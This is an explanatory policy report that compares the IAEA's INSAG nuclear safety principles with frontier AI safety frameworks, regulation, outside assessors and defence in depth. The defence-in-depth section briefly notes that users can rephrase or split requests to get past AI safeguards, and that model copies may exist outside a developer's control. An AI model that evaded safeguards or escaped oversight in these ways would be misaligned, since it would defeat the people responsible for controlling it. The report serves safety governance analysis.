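# The IAEA's INSAG Basic Safety Principles as a model for AI safety frameworks

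## What are the INSAG Basic Safety Principles?

The Basic Safety Principles are a set of objectives and principles for siting, designing, building and running nuclear power plants safely. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first set them out in *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), usually known by its series number, INSAG-3. The group issued a revision, INSAG-12, as *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). Both editions are advisory and do not bind governments or plant operators. INSAG's chair still cited them in the foreword to the group's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024).

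INSAG's members come from regulators, industry, technical support bodies, research institutes and universities. Under the IAEA's June 2022 *Terms of Reference* for the group, the Director General appoints up to 18 members for four years at a time. They serve in a personal capacity, do not represent their governments or employers, and cannot send deputies. The group's tasks include recommending the principles on which the IAEA should base its safety standards, but not writing the standards or inspecting plants.

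### Chernobyl and the case for common principles

Before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, the IAEA offered its members a series of Safety Guides, which the members drafted by consensus. According to the nuclear engineering course chapter *Whither Safety?* (2009), the guides contained useful advice but leaned towards the lowest common denominator and were not specific enough to change design or operation fundamentally. Some people have claimed that Chernobyl complied with all of them. *Whither Safety?* calls that claim disingenuous, but accepts that the accident forced the IAEA to rethink how effective its guidance was.

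In *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992), INSAG traced the accident to both the reactor's design and its operators. The nuclear chain reaction could surge in one operating mode, and under the conditions of the accident nothing could stop it quickly. The reactor also had no full containment building. The operators made mistakes because they did not fully understand their plant. INSAG found much the same kind of mistake behind the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979. It saw an underlying failure of management in both accidents, because nobody had an organised way to notice and correct weaknesses. That diagnosis helps to explain why the Basic Safety Principles, which engineers wrote for engineers, put management principles before technical ones.

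INSAG was already preparing a statement of principles when the Chernobyl accident led it to speed up the work. Specialists in different countries had already converged on these ideas over years of exchanging information. INSAG-3 was meant to state them in one place, with reasons, which no earlier document had done. In the foreword to the 1992 report, the Director General gives the political background in two premises. Each state is fully responsible for its own nuclear plants, so the agency can only advise. But an accident anywhere affects the public's view of nuclear power everywhere, so each state has an interest in how the others run their plants.

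The AI documents that invite comparison with INSAG's principles are frontier AI safety frameworks, which developers publish to explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is a voluntary framework. Its central table lists thresholds, such as a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, the table gives the measures Anthropic plans for itself and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.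 It also concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, which is roughly the kind of gap INSAG was trying to close between countries in 1988.

### From objectives to specific principles

INSAG-12 runs from the general to the particular:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objectives (3) | General nuclear safety; radiation protection; technical safety |
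| Fundamental principles: management (3) | Safety culture; responsibility of the operating organisation; regulatory control and independent verification |
| Fundamental principles: defence in depth (3) | Defence in depth; accident prevention; accident mitigation |
| General technical principles (9) | Proven engineering practices; quality assurance; self-assessment; peer reviews; human factors; safety assessment and verification; radiation protection; operating experience and safety research; operational excellence |
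| Specific principles | Siting; design; manufacturing and construction; commissioning; operation; accident management; decommissioning; emergency preparedness |

The general objective is to protect individuals, society and the environment by maintaining an effective defence against radiological hazard. According to *Whither Safety?*, INSAG adds in its commentary that a plant meeting this objective poses no more risk than competing ways of generating energy, and usually less, and that the operator may not set the benefits of nuclear power against that risk. Anthropic, by contrast, aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, and its published Risk Reports are meant to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

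Under the radiation protection objective, the operator keeps doses below the prescribed limits and, within those limits, as low as reasonably achievable. How low is reasonable depends on cost. Radiation protection specialists normally add that the operator should take economic and social factors into account, a qualifier that INSAG left out in 1988 and restored in 1999. An analyst may put a price on avoided radiation. *Whither Safety?* mentions a common figure of $100,000 per sievert (the unit of dose), which means the operator should consider a measure that costs less than that for each sievert it averts.

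The technical safety objective has three parts. The plant should prevent accidents with high confidence. For any accident the designers took into account, even a very improbable one, any radiological consequences should be minor. Severe accidents with serious radiological consequences should be extremely unlikely, and INSAG set numerical targets for this.

Below the objectives, the management principles assign duties. Everyone whose work affects the plant shares in its safety culture, meaning the commitment and habits that give safety the attention it warrants. The operating organisation bears ultimate responsibility for safety, and an independent regulator licenses and checks it. The other three fundamental principles concern defence in depth, which means providing successive levels of protection so that if one fails, the next prevents or limits harm. The general technical principles apply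 throughout a plant's life. For instance, its builders should rely on technology proven by testing and experience. The specific principles, of which INSAG-3 had fifty, cover each stage of the plant's life in turn.

Emergency planning shows how the levels connect. The technical safety objective covers the consequences of accidents as well as their prevention. The fundamental principle of accident mitigation follows from this objective and calls for measures inside and outside the plant that would substantially reduce the effects of a release. At the most concrete level, the operator and the local authorities prepare emergency plans before the plant starts up and rehearse them periodically. Emergency planning also affects the choice of site, because the roads or the population can make evacuation impossible. INSAG expected never to need the emergency measures, but it had evidence from two accidents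 for requiring them. At Chernobyl, evacuation greatly reduced the radiation exposure of people living nearby. At Three Mile Island, hardly any radiation escaped, but people over a wide area were frightened, partly because nobody had prepared for an accident.

### The form of the text

INSAG defines an objective as what to achieve and a principle as how to achieve it. Each is a short statement with a commentary that gives reasons and qualifications, so a reader who disagrees with a principle can see which objective it serves and argue from that objective.

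INSAG also says that its principles should be taken as a whole, not treated as a menu. Each level of the text, from objective to evacuation plan, depends on the others. For example, defence in depth works only if it is maintained, and maintenance depends on the management principles. This matters for AI because researchers have so far borrowed single ideas, mainly defence in depth and safety culture, and no published proposal appears to adopt the whole scheme.

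INSAG wrote the principles in the present tense. The one on safety culture begins, "An established safety culture governs the actions and interactions of all individuals", where INSAG could have written "should govern". The sentence describes a well-run plant as though every plant were one. *Whither Safety?* reads this as a clear message to operators whose plants did not fit the description that they should be changing at least their operating practices. The wording lets a group without authority set a standard without issuing an order, but it also leaves room for argument about whether a given plant already fits.

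INSAG-3 is neither a regulation nor an IAEA standard. *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, a 1989 report in the agency's journal on how the world had received INSAG-3, explained the difference. The IAEA's codes of practice for nuclear safety were internationally agreed recommendations adopted by its Board of Governors. INSAG consulted many outside experts, but the IAEA did not seek comments from member states before it published INSAG-3. This let the group avoid the consensus drafting that had weakened the older guides, but it also meant that no government had agreed to the principles. By 1992, INSAG was recommending that they become mandatory for future plants.

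### Reception and revision

The IAEA consulted on INSAG-3 only after publishing it. The agency presented the report at a symposium in Sorrento in March 1988, and the Director General then wrote to ask for comments. Individuals and organisations in 25 countries sent more than 56 sets of comments. Some were one person's remarks, while in others national authorities systematically compared the principles with their own rules. An INSAG working group reviewed the comments in February 1989.

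The response was favourable. Commenters found the document useful as a checklist of good practice, for training, and for drafting national regulations, and thought it would be especially valuable to a country starting a nuclear programme. INSAG was summarising the reception of its own work, so the praise deserves some caution, but the IAEA article also reports complaints. Some readers feared that the principles were open to subjective interpretation. Others expected problems with backfitting, which means modifying existing plants to meet newer expectations, and questioned whether INSAG was wise to appear to prescribe how operators arrange their management. Some also doubted that countries with established nuclear programmes needed the document. INSAG said it was disappointed by this and replied that the circumstances of the major accidents showed that the principles were needed everywhere.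 The United States and the Soviet Union both had long experience of nuclear power when their accidents happened, which supports this reply.

All three worries also apply to AI. Frontier developers already have models in use and hold firm views on how to run their companies, and Anthropic effectively admits that interpretation is a problem when it remarks on differing views of risk assessment.

Readers also noticed omissions. INSAG had deliberately left out the transport of nuclear materials, waste disposal and decommissioning. It also did not cover acts of war or sabotage, because it held that any response would depend strongly on national circumstances. In 1992, however, it listed protection against sabotage and armed attack among the features it wanted in future plants. The omission of war and sabotage matters most for a comparison with AI, because INSAG-3 is mainly about preventing accidents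 that nobody involved wants, whereas the first row of Anthropic's table concerns people who mean to do harm.

INSAG concluded in 1989 that an early revision was neither necessary nor advisable, because documents of this kind need some stability. It planned to reconsider in mid-1991, and the new edition appeared in 1999. That edition kept the three objectives and six fundamental principles. It expanded the general technical principles from six to nine, adding self-assessment (staff look for safety problems in their own work), peer review (outside experts compare a plant with others that perform well) and operational excellence (a plant keeps improving after it has met the requirements). It also gave more space to managing severe accidents, added decommissioning, and identified principles for future plants.

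Revisions come much faster in AI. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and version 3.4 was the ninth. INSAG condensed more than 35 years of reactor practice into principles, whereas Anthropic is writing its policy while the technology is still changing, and calls the policy a living document.

### Nuclear precedents in AI research

AI researchers have drawn on nuclear history for some time, though seldom on this part of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them by problem: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The INSAG principles belong in the last category, which Hatz describes as relatively new. Papers in this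 category look at nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Their recommendations include risk thresholds that developers set in advance, a duty to demonstrate that they stay below them, an independent oversight body, and incident reporting.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who say the two technologies are too different. He argues that, even without close similarity, the comparison can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But transferring a policy directly does require the domains to be alike, and using the INSAG principles as a template would be such a transfer. Hatz's defence therefore does not cover it, and the differences between reactors and AI models have to be considered for each principle.

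Much of the debate about international institutions concerns an "IAEA for AI", usually modelled on the agency's safeguards rather than its safety principles. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. They are part of the bargain the IAEA was created to administer, proposed to the United Nations by President Eisenhower, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons would receive help with civilian nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar International AI Agency, which would share the benefits of AI research and monitor compliance with its own safeguards, eventually through audits and inspections of data centres. States outside the regime could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield does borrow from reactor safety at one point, suggesting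 that a company might have to submit a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear plant submits a safety case.

INSAG kept safety separate from weapons safeguards, which its 1992 report places outside the group's mandate and confines to an appendix. A common objection to an IAEA for AI is that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. This objection has little force against the Basic Safety Principles, because they depend on an operator that is willing to apply them and someone outside the company who can tell whether it has, not on anyone finding a hidden reactor.

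## What gave advisory principles force, and do AI companies have the same supports?

INSAG could not enforce its three management principles, which covered safety culture, the operating organisation's responsibility and independent regulation. The principles got their force from a treaty, national licensing laws, and operators who inspected one another's plants. AI companies have some of these supports, mostly in a weaker form.

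### Safety culture

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and made it a fundamental principle two years later in INSAG-3. Readers then asked for a clearer definition and a way to tell whether a particular plant had such a culture. INSAG responded with the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also called INSAG-4. Its definition made attention to safety an "overriding priority" and covered both how an organisation is set up and the attitudes of its people.

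INSAG gave duties to policy makers, managers and individuals. Governments are to pass the necessary laws and give regulators money, staff and freedom from interference. The operating company is to issue a policy to all its staff that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. It is also to set up an internal unit to scrutinise practice at the plant, and employ enough experienced people that nobody has to rush safety work.

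Managers turn this policy into working conditions. They write down who is responsible for what, look for gaps and overlaps, and do not base rewards on output alone. They treat an error mainly as something to learn from. They discipline people for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, but avoid doing so in a way that encourages staff to hide mistakes, which INSAG called a delicate balance. Workers ask before a task what could go wrong and whether they need help. They stop and think when a problem arises, report what they find, and don't take shortcuts.

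INSAG expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it also listed visible signs that an assessor could look for, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, how long safety systems have been out of service, and how thoroughly the plant reviews significant events. Some of the best evidence appears when goals conflict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* singles out situations in which safety competes with production, schedule or cost. INSAG's own example is a manager who tells staff worried about a delay in restarting the plant that safety comes first.

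*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that a company cannot install a safety culture as it would a component. INSAG similarly thought good practices were insufficient if people applied them mechanically. An assessor can still examine what a company does when safety requires it to give something up, and two events in 2026 make that possible.

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a critical public statement later cited this decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). By INSAG's standard the change was a step backwards, because a commitment to stop is the plainest way of putting safety before schedule. A reasonable defence is that an AI developer that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, whereas a utility that shuts down a reactor loses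 money but does not make its neighbours' reactors more dangerous. However, every developer can believe that its competitors are less careful. Dropping the commitments also removed a test for outsiders, who could have seen whether the company paused at the point it had promised to.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3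 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

The public record does not settle which account is right. INSAG's principles allow a company to discipline its staff, but they also draw attention to the staff who remain. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An assessor could investigate this without resolving the dispute, for example by asking staff in confidence whether they would still raise a concern, or by comparing the number of concerns staff raised before and after October.

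### The operator and the regulator

Under INSAG's second management principle, responsibility for safety stays with the operating organisation. Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licence holder keeps the prime responsibility throughout the plant's life and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties too, but the operator must verify that they carry them out. INSAG explained why in *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (IAEA, INSAG-27, 2017), which it wrote in response to the Fukushima accident: if the operator does not lead, responsibility spreads so widely that no single body feels responsible.

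In the same report, INSAG described how a strong operator works internally. The operator knows enough to judge the work it buys from others. Its internal safety inspectors are outside the plant's line management and can report directly to the chief executive. Its safety committee includes independent experts. Its board puts nuclear safety before profits and share value. For directors worried about their duty to shareholders, INSAG added that preventing an accident also protects the shareholders' investment in the plant.

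An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers is both designer and operator, so the principle applies to it more simply than to a utility that buys its reactor from a vendor. It applies less neatly when other businesses build products on the model. INSAG wrote in 1992 that a reactor supplier's responsibility doesn't end with delivering a safe design. The supplier must also give the operator the information needed to run the plant within the assumptions of the safety analysis. A developer could have the same duty to its business customers. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run it. There may then be thousands of operators, many unknown to the developer, and INSAG's scheme doesn't obviously cover them.

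The third principle calls for a regulator that is independent of the operator and of anyone who promotes nuclear power. An operator may build and start a plant only after satisfying the regulator that the safety measures are adequate. The regulator then inspects the plant and can suspend or revoke the licence, but it does not manage safety itself. The IAEA's *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), or INSAG-13, warns that a regulator that dictates the form of an operator's safety management could weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility.

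INSAG called this arrangement self-regulation, meaning that the operator looks for and corrects its own faults while a regulator monitors how well it does so and steps in if performance declines. In debates about AI, by contrast, the term usually means that companies set their own rules and no regulator checks them.

### From advice to obligation

In 1992 INSAG called for its principles to become mandatory, but the call had no legal effect because INSAG was only an advisory group. The process that led to binding duties had begun earlier, when some readers of INSAG-3 told the IAEA that it needed a fundamental document, based on INSAG-3, to hold its separate safety codes together. INSAG agreed to take the idea to the advisory group on nuclear safety standards.

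The IAEA published a document of this kind, *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*, in 1993. The agency's Board of Governors approved it, so unlike INSAG-3 it had the formal backing of governments. It probably derives from INSAG-3, but this is the least well documented link in the chain. The best evidence is a general statement in a 1998 IAEA article that the agency bases its safety standards primarily on the recommendations of INSAG and the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

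Between 1992 and 1994, government experts drew up a treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) confirms that the treaty's obligations are based largely on the principles in the 1993 document. One of the treaty's objectives also closely follows INSAG's general safety objective. This resemblance suggests that INSAG influenced the treaty but doesn't prove it, because INSAG had written down ideas that specialists in many countries already shared. The Convention came into force on 24 October 1996 and had 95 parties by April 2024.

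In 2006 the IAEA merged the 1993 document with two others, on radioactive waste and radiation protection, into ten *Fundamental Safety Principles*. INSAG's three management principles are recognisable in both the treaty and the later text:

| INSAG's management principle | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Fundamental Safety Principles (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Organisations establish policies that give "due priority" to safety (Article 10) | Leadership and management for safety, including a safety culture (Principle 3) |
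| Responsibility of the operating organisation | Prime responsibility rests with the licence holder (Article 9) | Prime responsibility rests with whoever is responsible for the facility (Principle 1) |
| Regulatory control and independent verification | Licensing, inspection, enforcement, and a regulator separate from promoters of nuclear energy (Articles 7 and 8) | A legal framework with an independent regulator (Principle 2) |

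The Convention's "due priority" is slightly weaker than INSAG's "overriding priority". The obligations are also limited. The ten principles of 2006 bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists, while other states may choose whether to adopt them. The Convention is a treaty that binds its parties, but only to general principles, not detailed standards. If parties disagree about its meaning, they consult one another at a meeting. A state with an unsafe old plant must make all reasonably practicable improvements or else plan to shut it down, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic impact when it sets the shutdown date.

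The Convention mainly provides regular scrutiny by other governments. Each party reports on how it has met its obligations, the others send written questions, and all of them meet to discuss the answers, normally every three years. The debates are confidential. The reports were also once confidential by default, but since the seventh review meeting in 2017, the IAEA has published them unless the state concerned objects.

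Most of the principles' remaining force came from national law. The Convention requires each state to ban operating a plant without a licence, and according to the foreword to the 2006 principles, many states have chosen to use the IAEA's standards in their own regulations. An operator therefore answers to a national regulator that can close its plant, not to the IAEA. Some of this regulation predated the principles. In 1988, national authorities compared INSAG-3 with rules they already had. Advice on AI safety has no comparable licensing system behind it.

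### Principles or rules?

A government that wants to create legal duties for AI developers has to decide how detailed to make them. INSAG favoured principles, and wanted regulators to state their requirements clearly but without undue constraints or an insistence on past methods that would stifle innovation. This argument is stronger for AI than for reactors, because a detailed rule about testing may be obsolete before a regulator finishes writing it. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its own policy suggest how quickly that can happen.

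But a vague principle lets a company judge its own conduct, because almost any developer can claim to give safety due priority. A specific rule is easier to check, even for a regulator who knows much less than the company. INSAG's answer was a regulator competent enough to reject an operator's interpretation, but a government that has only just begun to regulate AI would find it hard to provide one.

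*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues, 2024) proposed dealing with the problem in stages. Policymakers would first require developers to follow high-level principles, and regulators would closely oversee how they did so. Governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise, and the regime would probably become more rule-based as practice matured. When the paper appeared, neither of the two main legal regimes for frontier developers was in operation.

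The EU's AI Act provides one such support. It places binding duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, send the results to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. The code also covers INSAG's first two management principles by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for risk within the company and promote a healthy risk culture. Companies that choose not to sign must still meet the Act's duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach those duties and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the market.

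California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on what companies say about themselves. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this can hold a company to a promise to pause only while the promise remains in the framework. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but this protection doesn't extend to reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR.

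Under both the EU and California regimes, a developer can release a model without asking permission. INSAG's regulator decides whether the safety case is good enough before a plant starts up, while the EU and California authorities mostly act on what developers report. The EU's powers come closer to INSAG's third principle, because the Commission can at least remove a model after release.

### Peer review and outside assessors

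Nuclear operators also check one another. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after Chernobyl. Both send teams, largely staff from other plants, to examine how a plant is run. They have also helped give the industry a common vocabulary. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* comes with a table that matches its terms to those of the US regulator and the IAEA, which helps operators and inspectors discuss the same weakness.

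INSAG-27 acknowledges that peer review has limits. Outsiders may see the reviewers as part of the industry, and the reviews may not be completely open, because confidentiality encourages frankness. The Fukushima accident happened even though Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, which an international team had reviewed in 2007, four years before the accident. Besides the plant's technical failures, INSAG pointed to the assumption that Japanese plants were safe enough, which people tended not to challenge because everyone concerned shared it.

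INSAG therefore proposed to arrange institutions as engineers arrange safety systems, in independent layers that no single failure can defeat. The industry supplies four layers: the operator with its suppliers, the other operators in the country, WANO's reviews, and reviews by bodies outside the industry such as the IAEA. The regulator forms a separate sub-system with its own internal checks and outside reviews. The public, the press and parliament form a further layer, which can push for changes in the law if operator and regulator both fail. INSAG thought that having to explain safety measures in public would make operators and regulators more careful, even though it did not expect the public to judge technical questions.

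AI developers have recently begun to build something like the nuclear industry's outermost layer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

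These arrangements are better than WANO's in one respect, because the assessors publish, and METR has already publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. Their weakness is that they depend on the company's consent. Unlike a bank examiner, METR is not backed by an authority with legal powers over the company it assesses. The assessments also depend heavily on whether staff feel free to talk to the assessors, so Korbak's account of the dismissals matters even to people who take no side in the dispute.

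The support AI companies most clearly lack is a system for holding each other to account, as INPO's members do, and US antitrust law may make one harder to build. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

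The suit concerns the pace of development, not reviews of a company's safety practices by a rival's engineers. INPO has run such reviews under US antitrust law for decades. But its founding members were mostly utilities with separate territories, so they had little to lose by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI companies compete directly for customers and staff, and a reviewer from a rival would learn commercially valuable information. Assessors from non-profit organisations avoid this problem, but they lack such a reviewer's experience of running a frontier AI company.

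## Does defence in depth work for AI systems?

An outside assessor of an AI company needs some idea of what good protection looks like, and INSAG's was defence in depth. AI developers have readily adopted the term, but they usually mean that they use several safeguards at once, which is only part of what INSAG asked for.

### INSAG's five levels

INSAG described five levels of defence in INSAG-3 and explained them at length in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Each level takes over if the one before it fails.

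Level 1 prevents abnormal operation. For example, engineers choose well-tested materials and leave a margin between the conditions they expect and those in which a component would fail. Level 2 detects and corrects departures from normal running, as when an automatic system limits the reactor's power before the emergency protection has to act. Level 3 controls design basis accidents, the ones designers build the safety systems to withstand. If a coolant pipe breaks, emergency cooling starts automatically to prevent damage to the fuel. Level 4 deals with more severe accidents. Staff may have to use equipment in ways its designers never intended, or pump in fresh water from any source they can find. At level 5, public authorities protect people outside the plant by sheltering or evacuating them and controlling food supplies.

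Early reactor designers worked with roughly the first three levels. They added severe accident management and off-site response later, after research and accidents had shown that conditions in a plant could go beyond what its designers had planned for.

The levels protect a set of physical barriers. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. INSAG kept levels and barriers distinct because barriers give too little assurance unless something keeps them intact. For instance, the cladding would overheat and fail without emergency cooling, which is not itself a barrier.

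Prevention comes first, because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal conditions. INSAG also ruled out using one protection to make up for the lack of another. According to the IAEA report, having several protections "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". An operator may not use its plans for managing severe accidents to excuse a poor design either. The extra levels are there for failures that nobody foresaw, so an operator who uses them to cover a known gap has less protection against those failures.

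### When protections fail together

Engineers rely on three properties to stop one fault from disabling several protections. Redundancy means having more than one device for the same job. Diversity means the devices work differently, so that a hidden flaw in one design does not stop them all. For example, one pump might have an electric motor and another might be driven by steam. Independence means that whatever disables one protection leaves the others working, which engineers achieve partly by putting them in separate places.

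A small calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose that each of two protections fails once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each protection's failures come from a cause that disables the other as well. The chance that both fail is then:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

That is about once in 925 demands, or eleven times as often. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of these failures. Adding a third protection with the same weakness would reduce the probability of joint failure only to about 0.00100, whereas three fully independent protections would fail together once in a million demands. Halving the proportion of failures with a shared cause would help more, reducing the probability for two protections to about 0.0006.

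Shared causes also matter in practice. The IAEA reported in its guidance on the subject that, in most then-recent plant risk assessments, these causes contributed significantly to the frequency of core damage.

The best-known case is Fukushima. The earthquake of March 2011 brought down the external power lines, and the tsunami then flooded emergency generators and several backup batteries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) wrongly attributes the loss of the external lines to the tsunami as well, but it is right in its main point, that the owner should have waterproofed some of the backup supplies or moved them to higher ground. The plant had redundant supplies, but they were not independent, because one flood could disable several of them. Fifteen years earlier, INSAG had warned that flooding was among the hazards that could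 both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

Engineers at the French utility EDF nevertheless concluded that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017, in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*). EDF runs reactors and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is fair because the plant failed to meet a condition that INSAG had already set.

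### Matching the levels to AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes defence in depth as a combination of independent technical, organisational and societal measures. It compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, so that harm gets through only where the holes line up. Some layers lie outside the AI model, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues think the approach suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than wider social effects such as those on the labour market.

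Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies' safety frameworks refer to defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives two examples from companies' other publications. Google DeepMind applies the idea to misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

Neither INSAG nor any AI developer appears to have matched the five nuclear levels to AI, so the matching below is this report's own, and other versions are possible.

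| INSAG's level | Possible AI counterpart | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevention | Training the model to behave safely | The training may not carry over to new situations |
| 2. Control of abnormal operation | Evaluation before release and monitoring in use | Testers may not look for the right behaviour |
| 3. Control of design basis accidents | Safeguards that block harmful outputs; limits on who can use the model and what it can do | Users may rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking steps |
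| 4. Management of severe accidents | Withdrawing the model or shutting down running copies | Copies may exist outside the developer's control |
| 5. Off-site response | Public emergency response | No defined area or single responsible authority |

The last two rows are the least developed in practice. Bengio and colleagues list eight general practices for reducing risk besides defence in depth, including access controls, continuous monitoring and promises to take specified measures when a model reaches a given capability. None is a plan for withdrawing a model that people already use, though releasing a model in stages or only through an online service keeps withdrawal possible.

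Public emergency response gets even less attention from companies, partly because it isn't their responsibility. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names society's ability to resist and recover from harm as the final layer, but leaves discussion of it to the 2026 report. In that report, Bengio and colleagues expect other measures to fail sometimes, and they list stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats among the things that would help society cope. INSAG also made public authorities responsible for emergency response, but it expected the operator to help them prepare. The nuclear industry has not finished this work either. A booklet for regulators from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency listed off-site measures among the areas that might need more attention, according to NucNet's *NEA publication offers guidance on defence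 in depth for regulators*.

The match is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the levels depend on having time to move from one to the next. Most reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the fault and perhaps restore a failed system. Misuse of an AI model can be complete after a single answer. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, that person still has them after the model is withdrawn, and the only level left is the public response.

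AI also lacks a close equivalent of the reactor's barriers, which all contain the same radioactive material. An output filter and the security that prevents theft of the model's weights are both something like barriers. A developer who followed INSAG would need further measures to keep them working, such as retesting the filter whenever the model changed.

INSAG's rule against operating with a level of defence missing might be the hardest part of its scheme for a company to accept. Bengio and colleagues write that layers can make up for flaws in one another. INSAG would agree about undiscovered flaws. But if a developer's monitoring broke down, the rule would require the developer to suspend the service until the monitoring worked again, even if all its filters were still in place.

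### Objections to the nuclear model

Ee and colleagues recommended defence in depth for frontier AI in 2023, but thought the nuclear version was "not a good model to copy directly". They preferred to learn from cybersecurity, where defenders look for gaps by reviewing the functions an organisation must perform, the stages of development, and the methods attackers use.

The first objection is that AI is software, which fails differently from hardware. A spare pump helps because pumps tend to break down one at a time. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the system's design, so two copies of the same filter will miss the same harmful request. It is also harder to estimate how often a software safeguard will fail, and without that estimate nobody can do the calculation above for a real AI system.

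In 1996 INSAG listed software reliability and common-cause effects among things that are hard to quantify, and said that a plant's design should limit their influence. Nuclear plants have since installed computer-based safety systems, and the IAEA began working to prevent common-cause failures in them after a group of its technical advisers raised the subject in 2003 and 2005. Nuclear engineers therefore have some experience with software. But a reactor's protection software has a narrow job that its designers can specify, whereas nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose language model.

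Ee and colleagues also point out that reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and that accidents typically progress from a core meltdown to the spread of radioactive material. AI designs change much faster. In 2016 the leading system was AlphaGo, which played a board game, and researchers introduced the architecture behind today's language models only in 2017. Defence in depth can outlast one generation of technology, as INSAG showed in 2024 when it published guidance on applying the principle to small modular reactors. But even a new type of reactor has fuel to cool and radioactive material to contain, while AI systems have no equivalent tasks that stay the same across designs.

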